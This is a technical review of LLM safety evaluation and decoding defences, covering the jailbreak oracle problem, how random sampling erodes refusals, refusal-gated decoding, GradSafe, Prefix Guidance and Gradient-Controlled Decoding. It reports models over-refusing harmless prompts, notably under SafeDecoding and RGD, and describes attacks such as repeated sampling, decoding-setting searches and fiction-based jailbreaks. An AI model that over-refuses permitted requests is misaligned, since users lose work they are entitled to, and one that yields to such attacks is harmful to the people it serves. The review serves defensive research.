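Sampling can turn up a harmful answer, but it can't prove that none exists. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, set out to answer that second question, which they call the jailbreak oracle problem. (They use "jailbreak" for a harmful response, not for a trick in the prompt.) Given a model, a prompt, a decoding rule and a judge, the task is to determine whether any response $r$ exists that the judge marks as harmful and that satisfies

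$$\Pr(r) \geq \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

where $n$ is the length of $r$ in tokens and $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled response. The threshold has to shrink with length because every extra token makes an exact wording less probable. If each token has an 80% probability, a particular 100-token response has a probability of about two in ten billion.

For most tests, Lin and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to one in 10,000 and describe this as covering harmful responses that may appear once in 10,000 generations. The definition does not support that description, because it compares the probability of one exact harmful wording with that of a typical exact wording, and both are tiny. A user's risk is the total probability of all harmful wordings, which could be much larger or smaller than one in 10,000.

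Lin and colleagues ran a directed search for harmful responses to 128 harmful prompts, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B with its default settings ($T = 0.6$ and top-p = 0.9), the search found a harmful response for 24.2% of prompts. With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90% of prompts, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20.

The two-token example explains the direction of this result. Under the default settings, top-p left Llama an average of about 2.3 candidate tokens at each step, while top-k = 5 always leaves five. Over 20 tokens, that allows roughly 20 million different responses with top-p and about 95 trillion with top-k.

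The 90% figure means that harmful responses remain possible under top-k, not that they are likely. Even at the default settings, ordinary random sampling with the same token budget found harmful responses for only 11.7% of prompts, about half as many as the search. This may be why the tests on reasoning models, which used ordinary sampling, found a milder effect from top-k than from temperature. Many developers also combine top-k with top-p, as in Qwen3's recommended settings, so top-p can still remove an unlikely start to a response.

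For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found no harmful response at the default settings but found one under every alternative. Lin and colleagues take this as support for Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that safety training overfits to the default decoding settings. However, 69.5% of the searches on this model at the default settings ran out of time, and only eight finished without finding a harmful response. A longer search might therefore have found harmful responses at the default settings for some of the 30 prompts.

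A model can avoid producing harmful text even when it has a wide choice of tokens. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's activations and train it to stay safe anyway. The search found no harmful responses at the default settings, and with top-k = 5 it found them for only 2.3% of prompts.

### Do greedy tests hide the risk of sampling?

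Many safety tests use one greedy answer per prompt, while deployed systems usually sample. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests create an "illusion of robustness" and that the illusion grows as models become more capable. They compare one greedy answer with eight sampled ones, and count the sampled test as a successful attack if any of the eight is harmful. The prompts include direct harmful requests and versions that wrap the same request in fiction or role-play. The table's final column gives their "illusion index", the difference between the sampled and greedy attack success rates as a share of the sampled rate.

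| Model | Greedy | Any of 8 samples | Difference (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 | 0.89 |

These numbers are probably not measurements. The table's caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations", although the text calls related curves empirical. The safety section doesn't give the number of prompts or name the judge. Another caption puts many models' attack success rates at 10–30% with 16 or 32 samples, yet all but one of the models in the table are already above 30% with eight samples. Drawing more samples cannot lower the chance that at least one is harmful, so that caption conflicts with the table.

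Even if the numbers are real, they are not evidence that a sampled answer is riskier than a greedy one, because the sampled test allows eight attempts and the greedy test only one. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average harm rate of 4.7% per sample, which is below the 6% greedy rate, would be enough to reach 32% over eight attempts. The comparison does illustrate how repeated attempts raise the chance of a harmful answer, but that follows from the formula for any model that sometimes gives one.

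The claim about capability depends on the choice of index. From the Mistral-7B row down, the difference between the two tests stays between 25 and 27 points. The index rises from 0.45 to 0.89 over those rows because the greedy rate falls, so the difference is a larger share of a smaller total. Joshi and colleagues therefore have evidence that greedy tests miss a larger proportion of the risk in models that look safer, but not evidence that they miss a larger amount.

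The counts from Angell and colleagues are better evidence because they come from actual answers to a stated set of requests. They confirm that a single greedy answer can greatly understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate rose from 1.6% under greedy decoding to 74.0% with repeated sampling. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest harm rate both under greedy decoding and after 10,000 samples, and the smallest difference between the two, so the counts don't suggest that the safest-looking models have the most hidden risk.

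## How often do current models lose refusals under random sampling, and can those refusals be kept?

The most detailed recent measurements come from Howard and colleagues, who also built a decoder that keeps most of the refusals sampling would lose. They tested seven open models: three from Alibaba's Qwen series, three from Google's Gemma 4 series, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Every model received the same 2,650 prompts, including 1,300 it should refuse and 1,350 it should answer. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions. The team took only plainly worded requests from WildJailbreak, so the study does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

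Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding, then ten times with random sampling at each of the temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three classifier models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Refusal preservation is the share of refusals under greedy decoding that were still refusals under sampling. Gibberish counted as a lost refusal.

The panel labelled somewhat too many answers as refusals. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, and the panel agreed with their majority on 45. In the other five cases, the panel labelled the answer a refusal and most of the researchers did not. Some of the answers counted as preserved refusals were therefore probably not refusals.

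### Refusals lost at ordinary and extreme temperatures

The table shows each model's refusal preservation under ordinary sampling, averaged over the three test sets. The last two columns give the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten sampled answers was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Kept, $T = 1.0$ | Kept, $T = 1.5$ | Kept, $T = 2.0$ | Lost in any of ten, $T = 1.0$ | Lost in any of ten, $T = 2.0$ |
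|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

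At $T = 2.0$, the models kept an average of 91.9% of their refusals, ranging from 83.98% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.87% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. At $T = 1.0$ the average was 96.8%, so doubling the temperature raised the share lost from about 3% to about 8%.

A temperature of 2.0 is well above what is normally used. Google DeepMind recommends 1.0 for every use of Gemma 4, with the same top-p and top-k values that the study used. The $T = 1.0$ column is therefore a fair guide to normal use of the Gemma models with thinking off. For Qwen3.8-27B without thinking, the model card *Qwen3.8 27B* recommends a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.80. The study used a higher top-p of 0.95, so even its $T = 1.0$ figure probably overstates how many refusals this model loses in normal use.

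The Llama results come from a less common setup. Llama's default top-p setting produced gibberish at $T = 2.0$, so the team used p-less sampling, which sets its cutoff automatically from the shape of the distribution.

Other work also suggests that temperature has a modest effect within the normal range. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran a fixed set of prompts 100 times each at several temperatures. Safety failures rose from about 5.5% of answers at $T = 0$ to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

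The any-of-ten figures exceed the losses per answer because they cover repeated attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the same effect in a repeat of Huang and colleagues' decoding attack. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate of a single attempt hardly changed with the decoding settings, but for the 7B version it rose more clearly with temperature. At higher temperatures, however, fewer prompts had a negligible chance of a harmful answer, so picking the worst of many answers gave very high success rates.

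The losses are also concentrated in certain prompts, which tended to fail repeatedly. If every refusal by Gemma-4-E4B had the same independent 4.8% chance of being lost at $T = 1.0$, 39% would be lost at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure was 16.9%.

Ten answers per prompt is a small sample. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3.2% of its refusals over ten attempts at $T = 1.0$, but Angell and colleagues got harmful answers to most of their requests when they drew 10,000 answers per request from the same model. Larsen found that the label changed for 23.6% of requests to Llama in five runs at $T = 1.0$. That figure would be higher partly because Larsen sampled from the whole vocabulary, counted changes to and from partial compliance, and included requests that the model did not usually refuse.

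### How refusal-gated decoding works

To keep these refusals, Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding (RGD). It uses the start of the greedy answer to predict whether the model would refuse, and samples at random only if it would not. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt and fills its key-value cache.
2. The decoder generates up to three tokens greedily. After each one, it compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. The text passes if it could still grow into a listed opening or already begins with one.
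3. If the text fails, the decoder deletes the trial tokens and samples an answer from the original prompt, reusing the cache.
4. If the text passes all three comparisons, greedy decoding continues. The decoder still switches to sampling if the text stops matching before it completes a listed opening. Otherwise, it returns the whole greedy answer, up to a limit of 128 tokens.

Suppose the greedy answer starts "I can help". The text passes after "I" and "I can" because both could still become "I cannot". The word "help" rules that out, so the decoder deletes all three tokens and samples a new answer. If the greedy answer starts "I'm sorry, but I", the text keeps matching and the user receives the complete refusal.

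The list combines standard phrases from JailbreakBench, a few the team wrote by hand, and two to 20 per model that software extracted from that model's own refusals. The software kept an extracted phrase only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals. This rule excludes openings such as "I can help", which start some refusals but also many ordinary answers.

The team also tried a more lenient version on Llama. When the greedy token didn't fit any known refusal but refusal words were still fairly likely, this version chose one of those words and continued. At $T = 2.0$, its most lenient setting raised refusal preservation on WildJailbreak from 98.5% to 99.3%. But on JailbreakBench, the share of prompts the model handled correctly fell from 89% to 84%, so the team kept the strict version.

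### Why other prompts keep their usual range of answers

Let $R(x) = 1$ if the greedy trial for prompt $x$ looks like a refusal, and 0 otherwise. Write $g(x)$ for the greedy answer and $S_T(x)$ for an ordinary random answer at temperature $T$. The decoder returns

$$Y(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } R(x) = 1 \\ S_T(x) & \text{if } R(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The decoder settles $R(x)$ before it makes any random draw, and it deletes the trial tokens before sampling. If $R(x) = 0$, every possible answer $y$ therefore has the same probability as it would without the gate:

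$$\Pr(Y(x) = y) = p_T(y \mid x)$$

Keeping the trial tokens would break this equality, because every answer would then start with greedily decoded tokens. Sampling an answer first and replacing it if it looked unsuitable would also break it, because the answers kept would be a biased sample. SafeDecoding, which shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, changes the distribution for harmless prompts too.

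The equality preserves variety but does not make the answers any safer.

### Reading the decision from the model's activations

A variant called RGD-residual can often skip the greedy trial. It uses the linear classifier described earlier to estimate, from the prompt alone, how likely the greedy answer is to be a refusal. If the estimate is very low, the decoder starts sampling at once. If it is very high, the decoder returns the greedy answer, even if the answer's opening is not on the list. Otherwise, it compares the opening with the list as usual.

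The team set both thresholds on 500 separate prompts. The low threshold could let through at most 0.5% of refusals. The high threshold had to be at least 98% accurate on prompts that the text comparison would have released to sampling. No high threshold met that standard for Llama, because the text comparison had missed only eight refusals. Llama's version can therefore skip the trial to start sampling but not to return a refusal.

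### Comparison with prompt classifiers

Howard and colleagues also tested three detectors that flag harmful prompts: Llama Guard 4, a smaller classifier called Shieldstral, and TPC, a probe on the target model's activations. They used greedy decoding for flagged prompts and ordinary sampling for the rest. They also tested a simple version of their own method, which generates a complete greedy answer before deciding whether to sample.

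The table averages refusal preservation over all models and test sets. The other columns give the range across models and cover only prompts that greedy decoding did not refuse. Latency is the median time to complete a request.

| Method | Refusals kept, $T = 2.0$ | Answered JailbreakBench prompts left to sampling | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 91.9% | 100% | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 95.3% | 86–94% | 4.5–18.7% |
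| Shieldstral | 97.5% | 47–60% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 97.3% | 23–39% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Full greedy answer first | 98.3% | 98–100% | 93–99% |
| RGD | 98.3% | 98–100% | 2.2–4.3% |
| RGD-residual | 98.1% | 98–100% | 0–0.5% |

RGD keeps as many refusals as generating the full greedy answer, with a small fraction of the delay. Shieldstral and TPC keep nearly as many and are usually faster than RGD, but they divert many prompts that the model would have answered. The latency of RGD-residual is less certain because, for six of the seven models, the team computed the activations in advance and excluded the classifier from the timing. Only the Llama test included it, and the added delay was 0.2%.

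JailbreakBench is hard for the detectors because it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. Of the 97 prompts that Llama answered under greedy decoding, TPC diverted about 75 from sampling to greedy decoding. Only eight of the 97 were harmful, so at least 67 of the diverted prompts were harmless. Llama still answered these, only without the variety that sampling provides. An operator who used the same flags to block prompts outright would have refused all of them.

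The comparison favours RGD in one respect, because it measures how well each method reproduces the model's own greedy decision, whereas the detectors are designed to recognise harm. If a detector flags a harmful prompt that the model would answer, the study counts the flag as an unwanted diversion, although an operator with a hard block would want it.

RGD helps most against repeated attempts. At $T = 2.0$, ordinary sampling produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers for 14.5–38.2% of refused prompts, and RGD reduced this to 1.5–11.9%. When the gate detects a refusal, the user gets the same greedy text every time, apart from rare rounding differences, so repeating the request does not help. Rewording the request, however, leads to a new greedy decision.

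### Which refusals still get lost?

RGD loses a refusal when the text comparison fails to recognise the greedy refusal and the random answer that replaces it is not a refusal. The share of refusals lost is therefore roughly the product of these two rates. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate of unrecognised refusals, 20.3%, but only 20.6% of the replacement answers were non-refusals. The product is 4.2%, close to the measured loss of 4.3%, which also includes gibberish. For Llama, the two rates were 2.5% and 40.4%, and the measured loss was 1.1%.

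These rates also limit how many refusals repeated sampling could break. With an unchanged prompt, even thousands of attempts could break only the refusals that the gate fails to detect, which are roughly 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals and 2.5% of Llama's.

Across all seven models, the gate missed 715 of 8,512 greedy refusals. In 37% of these cases the model opened by deflecting, for example by describing its purpose as giving helpful and legal advice. In another 26% it objected to the request, for example by saying that the act was illegal. A further 25% were explicit refusals in words not on the list, such as "No, I cannot". A longer list would catch some of these, but many deflecting phrases also begin ordinary answers. The activation classifier can help because it doesn't depend on wording. On Qwen2.5's calibration prompts, it recovered 17 of the 44 refusals that the text comparison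 had missed.

### Why a changed opening is usually still a refusal

To see how high temperature disrupts refusals, researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts that it refused under greedy decoding with an opening from a list of standard phrases. At $T = 2.0$, 43% of sampled answers departed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens. Of all the samples, 19% began with a different phrase from the list and 24% with something not on it. Most of the answers that departed from the greedy wording still refused, so the share of refusals lost was much lower than 43%.

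Qwen2.5 refused 1,019 harmful prompts across all three test sets under greedy decoding. A larger count, with ten samples for each of those prompts, shows how the wording changed.

| Type of sampled answer | $T = 1.0$ | $T = 2.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a listed opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

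A test that counted only the listed openings would show refusals falling by 25 percentage points between the two temperatures, but the panel found a fall of only about three. Studies that detect refusals by searching for set phrases can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of temperature. The panel may understate it, since in all five cases where it disagreed with the researchers, it had wrongly labelled an answer as a refusal.

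The team also looked for signs of refusal inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features. One feature tended to be active during refusals. It was active at 56.1% of the first four tokens when a sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26.3% when the sample opened with a different listed refusal. Howard and colleagues conclude that high temperature weakens the model's internal refusal signal even when the answer starts with a refusal. But an automated description of the feature links it to "refusal-style wording", so it may just respond less to unusual phrasing. The measurements also do not show that a weaker signal makes the model more likely to comply later in the answer.

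### Lost refusals and harmful answers

Losing a refusal can be harmless, or even correct. Gemma-4-E2B refused 1,313 prompts under greedy decoding, but it should have answered 228 of them. Some lost refusals are replaced by gibberish, which made up as much as 7.2% of one group of Qwen3.8's answers to WildJailbreak prompts at $T = 2.0$.

Sampling can add refusals as well as remove them. On WildJailbreak at $T = 2.0$, Llama lost 7.9% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding, but the share of harmful prompts it refused fell only from 73.7% to 71.9%. Much of the loss was offset because Llama refused some harmful prompts under sampling that it had answered under greedy decoding. Qwen3.8's refusal rate fell further on the same test set, from 88.3% to 78.7%.

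RGD keeps most of the refusals that greedy decoding produces and adds some that sampling produces by chance, so it can refuse more often than either method alone. It raised Llama's refusal rate on those harmful prompts to 75.7%. Across all models and test sets, it refused 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than ordinary sampling. The same mechanism increases over-refusal. The share of harmless prompts answered fell by 0.2 to 8.1 points, with the largest drop for Gemma-4-E4B on JailbreakBench, from 76.6% to 68.5%.

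The team also tested prompts that got a harmless non-refusal under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the answers sampled for these prompts at $T = 2.0$ were harmful. RGD does not reduce this risk, because it normally sends these prompts to ordinary sampling.

Thirty-one prompts give a rough idea of how often a lost refusal leads to harm, though they are too few and too unusual to give a general rate. For each one, the greedy answer began by complying and declined later, so the gate did not detect the refusal. Their 310 sampled answers at $T = 2.0$ included 104 coherent non-refusals and 31 harmful answers. So at most 30% of the non-refusals were harmful, and fewer if the judges counted any refusals or gibberish as harmful.

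### Prompts that the model already answers

RGD adds no protection when greedy decoding already answers a harmful prompt. Across the seven models, greedy decoding refused 73.7% to 88.3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, so RGD added no protection on the other 11.7% to 26.3%. Not all of the answers to those prompts were harmful.

A gate that copies the greedy decision also cannot stop a jailbreak that makes the model comply under greedy decoding. It would not have blocked the six unsafe clinical requests that Gemma-3-27B answered for Hauke and colleagues, because it would have sent them on to sampling. In Broadwater's test, the failure rate at $T = 0$ was already almost three-quarters of the rate at $T = 1.0$. To prevent these failures, an operator needs to act on a detector that recognises harm independently of the model's decision to refuse.

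## What does a prefilled refusal add to a detector?

A prefilled refusal helps only if flagged prompts get safer answers with it than without it. Amazon researchers Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026) argue in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* that it helps. Their system, GCD, flags prompts with a test adapted from an earlier detector, GradSafe, and starts the answer to every flagged prompt with "Sorry". Their results are useful for comparing the two detectors, but they don't measure the prefill's effect.

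### How GradSafe flags a prompt

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs that a prompt is harmful in a model's gradients. A gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, which here shows how a small change to that parameter would affect the probability of a particular answer. Developers use gradients to update a model during training, but GradSafe computes them without changing the model.

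The method pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure". A safety-trained model gives "Sure" a low probability after a harmful request, and the gradient shows which parameters would need to change to raise it. Xie and colleagues suggest that those changes would undo the safety training, so they should be similar for all harmful prompts and different from the changes for harmless ones.

The detector needs a one-off setup:

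1. Compute the gradients for two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, each paired with "Sure".
2. Cut every gradient matrix into its rows and columns. Llama-2-7B-Chat has about 2.5 million of these slices.
3. Average the two harmful gradients, slice by slice, to make a reference.
4. Measure how closely each prompt's slices match the reference, using cosine similarity, which runs from –1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Keep a slice as "safety-critical" if the average for harmful prompts exceeds the average for harmless ones by more than 1.

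Because similarity can't exceed 1, a slice passes the last rule only if the harmless gradients point away from the reference on average. In Llama-2, 11.8% of rows and 3.5% of columns passed.

To check a new prompt $x$, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure", computes its gradient $g_i(x)$ on each slice $i$ in the safety-critical set $C$, and averages the similarities to the reference slices $u_i$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \cos\big(g_i(x),\, u_i\big)$$

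The detector flags a prompt if $s(x)$ is above 0.25. At this threshold, it flagged 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and about two-thirds of those in ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, was 86% on XSTest and 75% on ToxicChat.

The detector's performance depends on which answer is paired with the prompt. On XSTest, AUPRC was 0.936 with "Sure", 0.914 with "I'm sorry" and 0.687 with the neutral "I". (AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1.0.) The detector also relies on the model's safety training. AUPRC fell to 0.574 on the version of Llama-2 without that training.

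GradSafe is a classifier, and its paper doesn't say what a chatbot should do with a flagged prompt. In the GradSafe paper, Xie and colleagues call detection a "first line of defense" that developers could build into chatbots, and they also propose using it to screen fine-tuning data. Chiniya and colleagues describe GradSafe as detect-only, with generation resuming as normal after a flag, but an operator could just as well connect it to a hard block.

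### Prefix Guidance uses the refusal as a test

An earlier defence, *Prefix Guidance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also combines a refusal opening with a classifier, but in the opposite order. It starts the answer to every prompt, even a harmless one, with refusal words, and then applies the classifier to the model's continuation.

The model tends to continue a prefilled refusal by explaining that a harmful request is illegal or unethical, but it has to invent an excuse for refusing a harmless one. Asked to name three topics from a list, for example, Vicuna apologised that the list was incomplete. A small classifier reads the first 50 tokens of the continuation and decides which kind of reason it contains. If the reason is harm, the model finishes the refusal. Otherwise the system discards the text and lets the model answer the original prompt normally.

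The team tested prefixes of different lengths and chose one for each model. They used "I'm sorry, but I cannot" for Vicuna and only "I" for Llama-2. To train the classifier, they had Vicuna continue a refusal for 1,550 harmful instructions and 1,550 ordinary ones.

The test of the defence used 50 harmful requests under each of five jailbreak methods. On Vicuna, average attack success fell from 94.4% to 12.8%, though one method still succeeded 54% of the time. The average quality score for ordinary answers fell from 4.04 to 3.87 out of 5. The trial text also delays every harmless answer by 50 tokens.

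These success rates come from a program that counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase on a list. The results for a third model, Guanaco, show that this count can be badly wrong. Under a jailbreak based on layered fiction, the program counted only 12% of the defended answers as successful attacks, but GPT-4o mini gave the same answers an average harm score of 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the 12% had all scored 5 and the rest had scored 1, the average would have been 1.48, so at least 22 of the 44 answers counted as refusals must have scored above 1. The phrase list includes "I understand" and "However, I must", which characters in a story could easily say.

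### How Gradient-Controlled Decoding works

GCD goes back to detecting first. It computes two gradients for each prompt, one paired with "Sure" and one with "Sorry", and compares each with the gradients of known harmful prompts. The paired words are called anchors. GCD flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds:

$$f(x) = 1 \iff s_{\text{Sure}}(x) > t_{\text{Sure}} \ \text{ and } \ s_{\text{Sorry}}(x) > t_{\text{Sorry}}$$

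The references come from 20 template prompts, ten harmful and ten harmless, whereas GradSafe normally used four. If a prompt isn't flagged, the model responds as usual. If it is flagged, GCD writes the first one or two tokens of a refusal, and the model continues from there with its usual sampling.

Chiniya and colleagues give the preset text as "Sorry, I can't". Most tokenizers would split that into more than two tokens, so a preset of one or two tokens would probably end at "Sorry" or the comma after it. The model would then have to generate "I can't".

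The paper is also unclear about how the team set the thresholds. It first attributes them to precision-recall curves "derived from the 20-template calibration set", but the curves it shows are for the test sets, ToxicChat and XSTest, and it later describes choosing thresholds from those curves. If the team tuned GCD on the test prompts, its scores would overstate its performance on new ones. GradSafe used the same threshold of 0.25 on both sets.

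GCD adds 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token on the three models timed. That is surprisingly fast for a method that needs two sets of gradients, because computing gradients normally takes longer than processing the prompt. The paper doesn't explain how GCD runs this fast.

### What the preset tokens guarantee

Write $a$ for the preset tokens and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens the model adds. Every answer to a flagged prompt starts with $a$, whatever the temperature, top-k or top-p. The rest has the probability

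$$p(y \mid x, a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_T(y_t \mid x, a, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Temperature and truncation still affect every factor in this product. The preset tokens may make a refusal much more likely by changing the context, but they don't rule out any continuation. An output such as "Sorry, I can't recommend this, but here is how people do it" satisfies the guarantee as well as a real refusal does.

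In their abstract, Chiniya and colleagues promise "first-token safety regardless of sampling strategy", which is accurate if it means only that the first token belongs to a refusal. They label their examples "deterministically guaranteed refusal", which is wrong because only the first words are fixed, and whether an answer is a refusal depends on all of it.

The guarantee also applies only to prompts that GCD flags. According to the paper, GCD missed 27% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat and 9% of those in XSTest, so those prompts got no preset tokens.

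The team also claims that GCD would ensure refusal even if someone later fine-tuned the model. But fine-tuning can change how the model continues after "Sorry" and can damage the detector. Xie and colleagues found that their version of the detector hardly worked on a model without safety training, so fine-tuning that removed this training could also stop GCD from flagging the prompt.

### The published results

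The next table gives the main results as published, in percent. "FP" is the paper's false-positive rate and "ASR" its attack success rate. The last three rows show models with no added defence, and SafeDecoding is the method that shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens. The paper doesn't give the temperature or the values of $k$ and $p$.

| Method | ToxicChat recall | ToxicChat FP | ToxicChat ASR | XSTest recall | XSTest FP | XSTest ASR |
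|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 66.39 | 1.55 | 33.60 | 95.00 | 7.11 | 5.00 |
| GCD | 72.67 | 2.54 | 27.32 | 91.00 | 3.33 | 9.00 |
| SafeDecoding | 92.62 | 62.89 | 7.38 | 100.00 | 45.11 | 0.00 |
| Greedy | 67.67 | 15.50 | 32.32 | 96.50 | 57.56 | 3.50 |
| Top-k | 50.50 | 11.51 | 49.49 | 86.50 | 38.00 | 13.50 |
| Top-p | 57.57 | 10.51 | 42.42 | 83.50 | 41.11 | 16.50 |

GCD has a lower attack success rate than GradSafe on ToxicChat but a higher one on XSTest (9% against 5%). Its false positive rate is lower than GradSafe's on XSTest (3.33% against 7.11%) but more than 1.5 times as high on ToxicChat. According to the abstract, GCD reduces false positives by 52% across the test sets, but that roughly matches only the XSTest result.

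A third test set, AdvBench, contains only harmful prompts, so every method has zero false positives on it. The methods' attack success rates also barely differ, since even the undefended model refused 98.5% to 99.5% of the prompts.

The abstract also says that GCD lowers attack success by up to 10% compared with the strongest decoding-only defence, while Chiniya and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 20%. Neither figure fits the table if SafeDecoding counts as a decoding-only defence, because attacks succeed less often against it than against GCD on ToxicChat and XSTest, and equally often on AdvBench. GCD may still be the better choice because SafeDecoding refuses far too many harmless prompts.

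### Attack success is just 100 minus recall

For every method and test set in the table, recall and attack success add up to 100%, apart from rounding. For GCD on XSTest, for example, $91.00 + 9.00 = 100$. This is expected in the undefended rows, because recall there is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused. For GradSafe, though, recall is the share that the detector flagged. Xie and colleagues reported almost identical figures for the detector alone, without generating any answers.

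GradSafe's score therefore counts every flagged prompt as refused. Chiniya and colleagues criticise GradSafe mainly because it has no hard block, so a flagged prompt can still produce unsafe text, but their table doesn't measure how often that happens.

If GradSafe only flagged harmful prompts, without blocking them or forcing a refusal, its attack success rate should match the undefended model's. On XSTest, that would be 3.5% with greedy decoding, 13.5% with top-k and 16.5% with top-p. If GradSafe blocked every prompt it flagged, the rate would be at most the published 5%, and would reach that only if the model answered all ten prompts that GradSafe missed.

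GCD's own row also seems to count flags and not answers, although the paper says that it measures refusals by searching the generated text for set phrases. Two comparisons on XSTest point to this, assuming that the rows come from the same model:

- GCD missed 18 of the 200 harmful prompts, and the table counts all 18 as successful attacks. With greedy decoding and no defence, the model failed to refuse only seven of the 200. It would therefore have refused at least 11 of the 18 without any help from GCD.
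- GCD's precision implies 15 false positives. The undefended model refused at least 76 harmless prompts under every decoding setting. GCD sends unflagged prompts to that same model, so the full system should have refused far more than 15.

The second comparison matters to anyone considering GCD, because the paper presents GCD's false-positive rate as the over-refusal rate. Users would also see the model refuse harmless requests without GCD's intervention.

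If the team did search GCD's answers for refusal phrases, that would not have measured leakage either. An answer that starts with "Sorry, I can't" contains a listed phrase even if unsafe text follows, so every flagged prompt would count as refused.

The XSTest figures still provide some evidence of leakage. With top-p, the undefended model failed to refuse 33 harmful prompts. GradSafe missed ten, so it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33. GCD missed 18, so it must have flagged at least 15. Detection alone would have left all of these flagged prompts without a recognised refusal, so the prefill had a chance to change the outcome. The paper doesn't report what the model wrote after "Sorry" in these cases.

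Howard and colleagues found that phrase matching can miss refusals produced by sampling, so even these counts may overstate the leakage. Missed refusals might also explain part of the gap on ToxicChat, where the model refused 67.7% of harmful prompts with greedy decoding but 50.5% with top-k.

The attack success rate can be much lower than a detector's miss rate. In an independent test reported in *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran GradSafe with a hard block in front of Llama-3-8B against nine kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-4o judging the answers. On average, GradSafe missed 64.0% of the attacks, but only 22.4% of attacks produced a harmful answer. Subtracting recall from 100 to estimate attack success would have given almost three times the measured rate.

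The result is still bad for GradSafe, since attack success without any detector was 23.7%. GradSafe flagged over a third of the attacks but prevented very little harm, so most of the attacks it flagged would probably have failed anyway. The comparison isn't exact, because three of the nine attack methods adapt their prompts to the defence. But if the model would refuse most flagged prompts anyway, neither blocking them nor prefilling a refusal can improve much on detect-only.

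### The rows use different samples and denominators

The number of prompts GCD flagged on XSTest can be calculated from the published percentages. It flagged 91% of the 200 harmful prompts, which is 182. Its precision was 92.38%, so it flagged 182/0.9238 ≈ 197 prompts in all, and 15 of them were harmless. The paper's 3.33% is those 15 as a share of all 450 prompts. A false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless prompts flagged, which here is 15 out of 250, or 6%.

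The table below gives the same reconstruction for each method. The counts are inferences, since the paper does not list them. Ranges reflect uncertainty about the sample size.

| Method | ToxicChat harmful prompts caught | ToxicChat harmless prompts caught | XSTest harmful prompts caught | XSTest harmless prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 243 of 366 | 79 (1.7%) | 190 of 200 | 32 (12.8%) |
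| GCD | 266 of 366 | 129 (2.7%) | 182 of 200 | 15 (6.0%) |
| SafeDecoding | 339 of 366 | 3,197 (67.8%) | 200 of 200 | 203 (81.2%) |
| Greedy | 67 of 99 | 31 (15.5–30.7%) | 193 of 200 | 115 (46.0–57.5%) |
| Top-k | 50 of 99 | 23 (11.5–22.8%) | 173 of 200 | 76 (30.4–38.0%) |
| Top-p | 57 of 99 | 21 (10.5–20.8%) | 167 of 200 | 82 (32.8–41.0%) |

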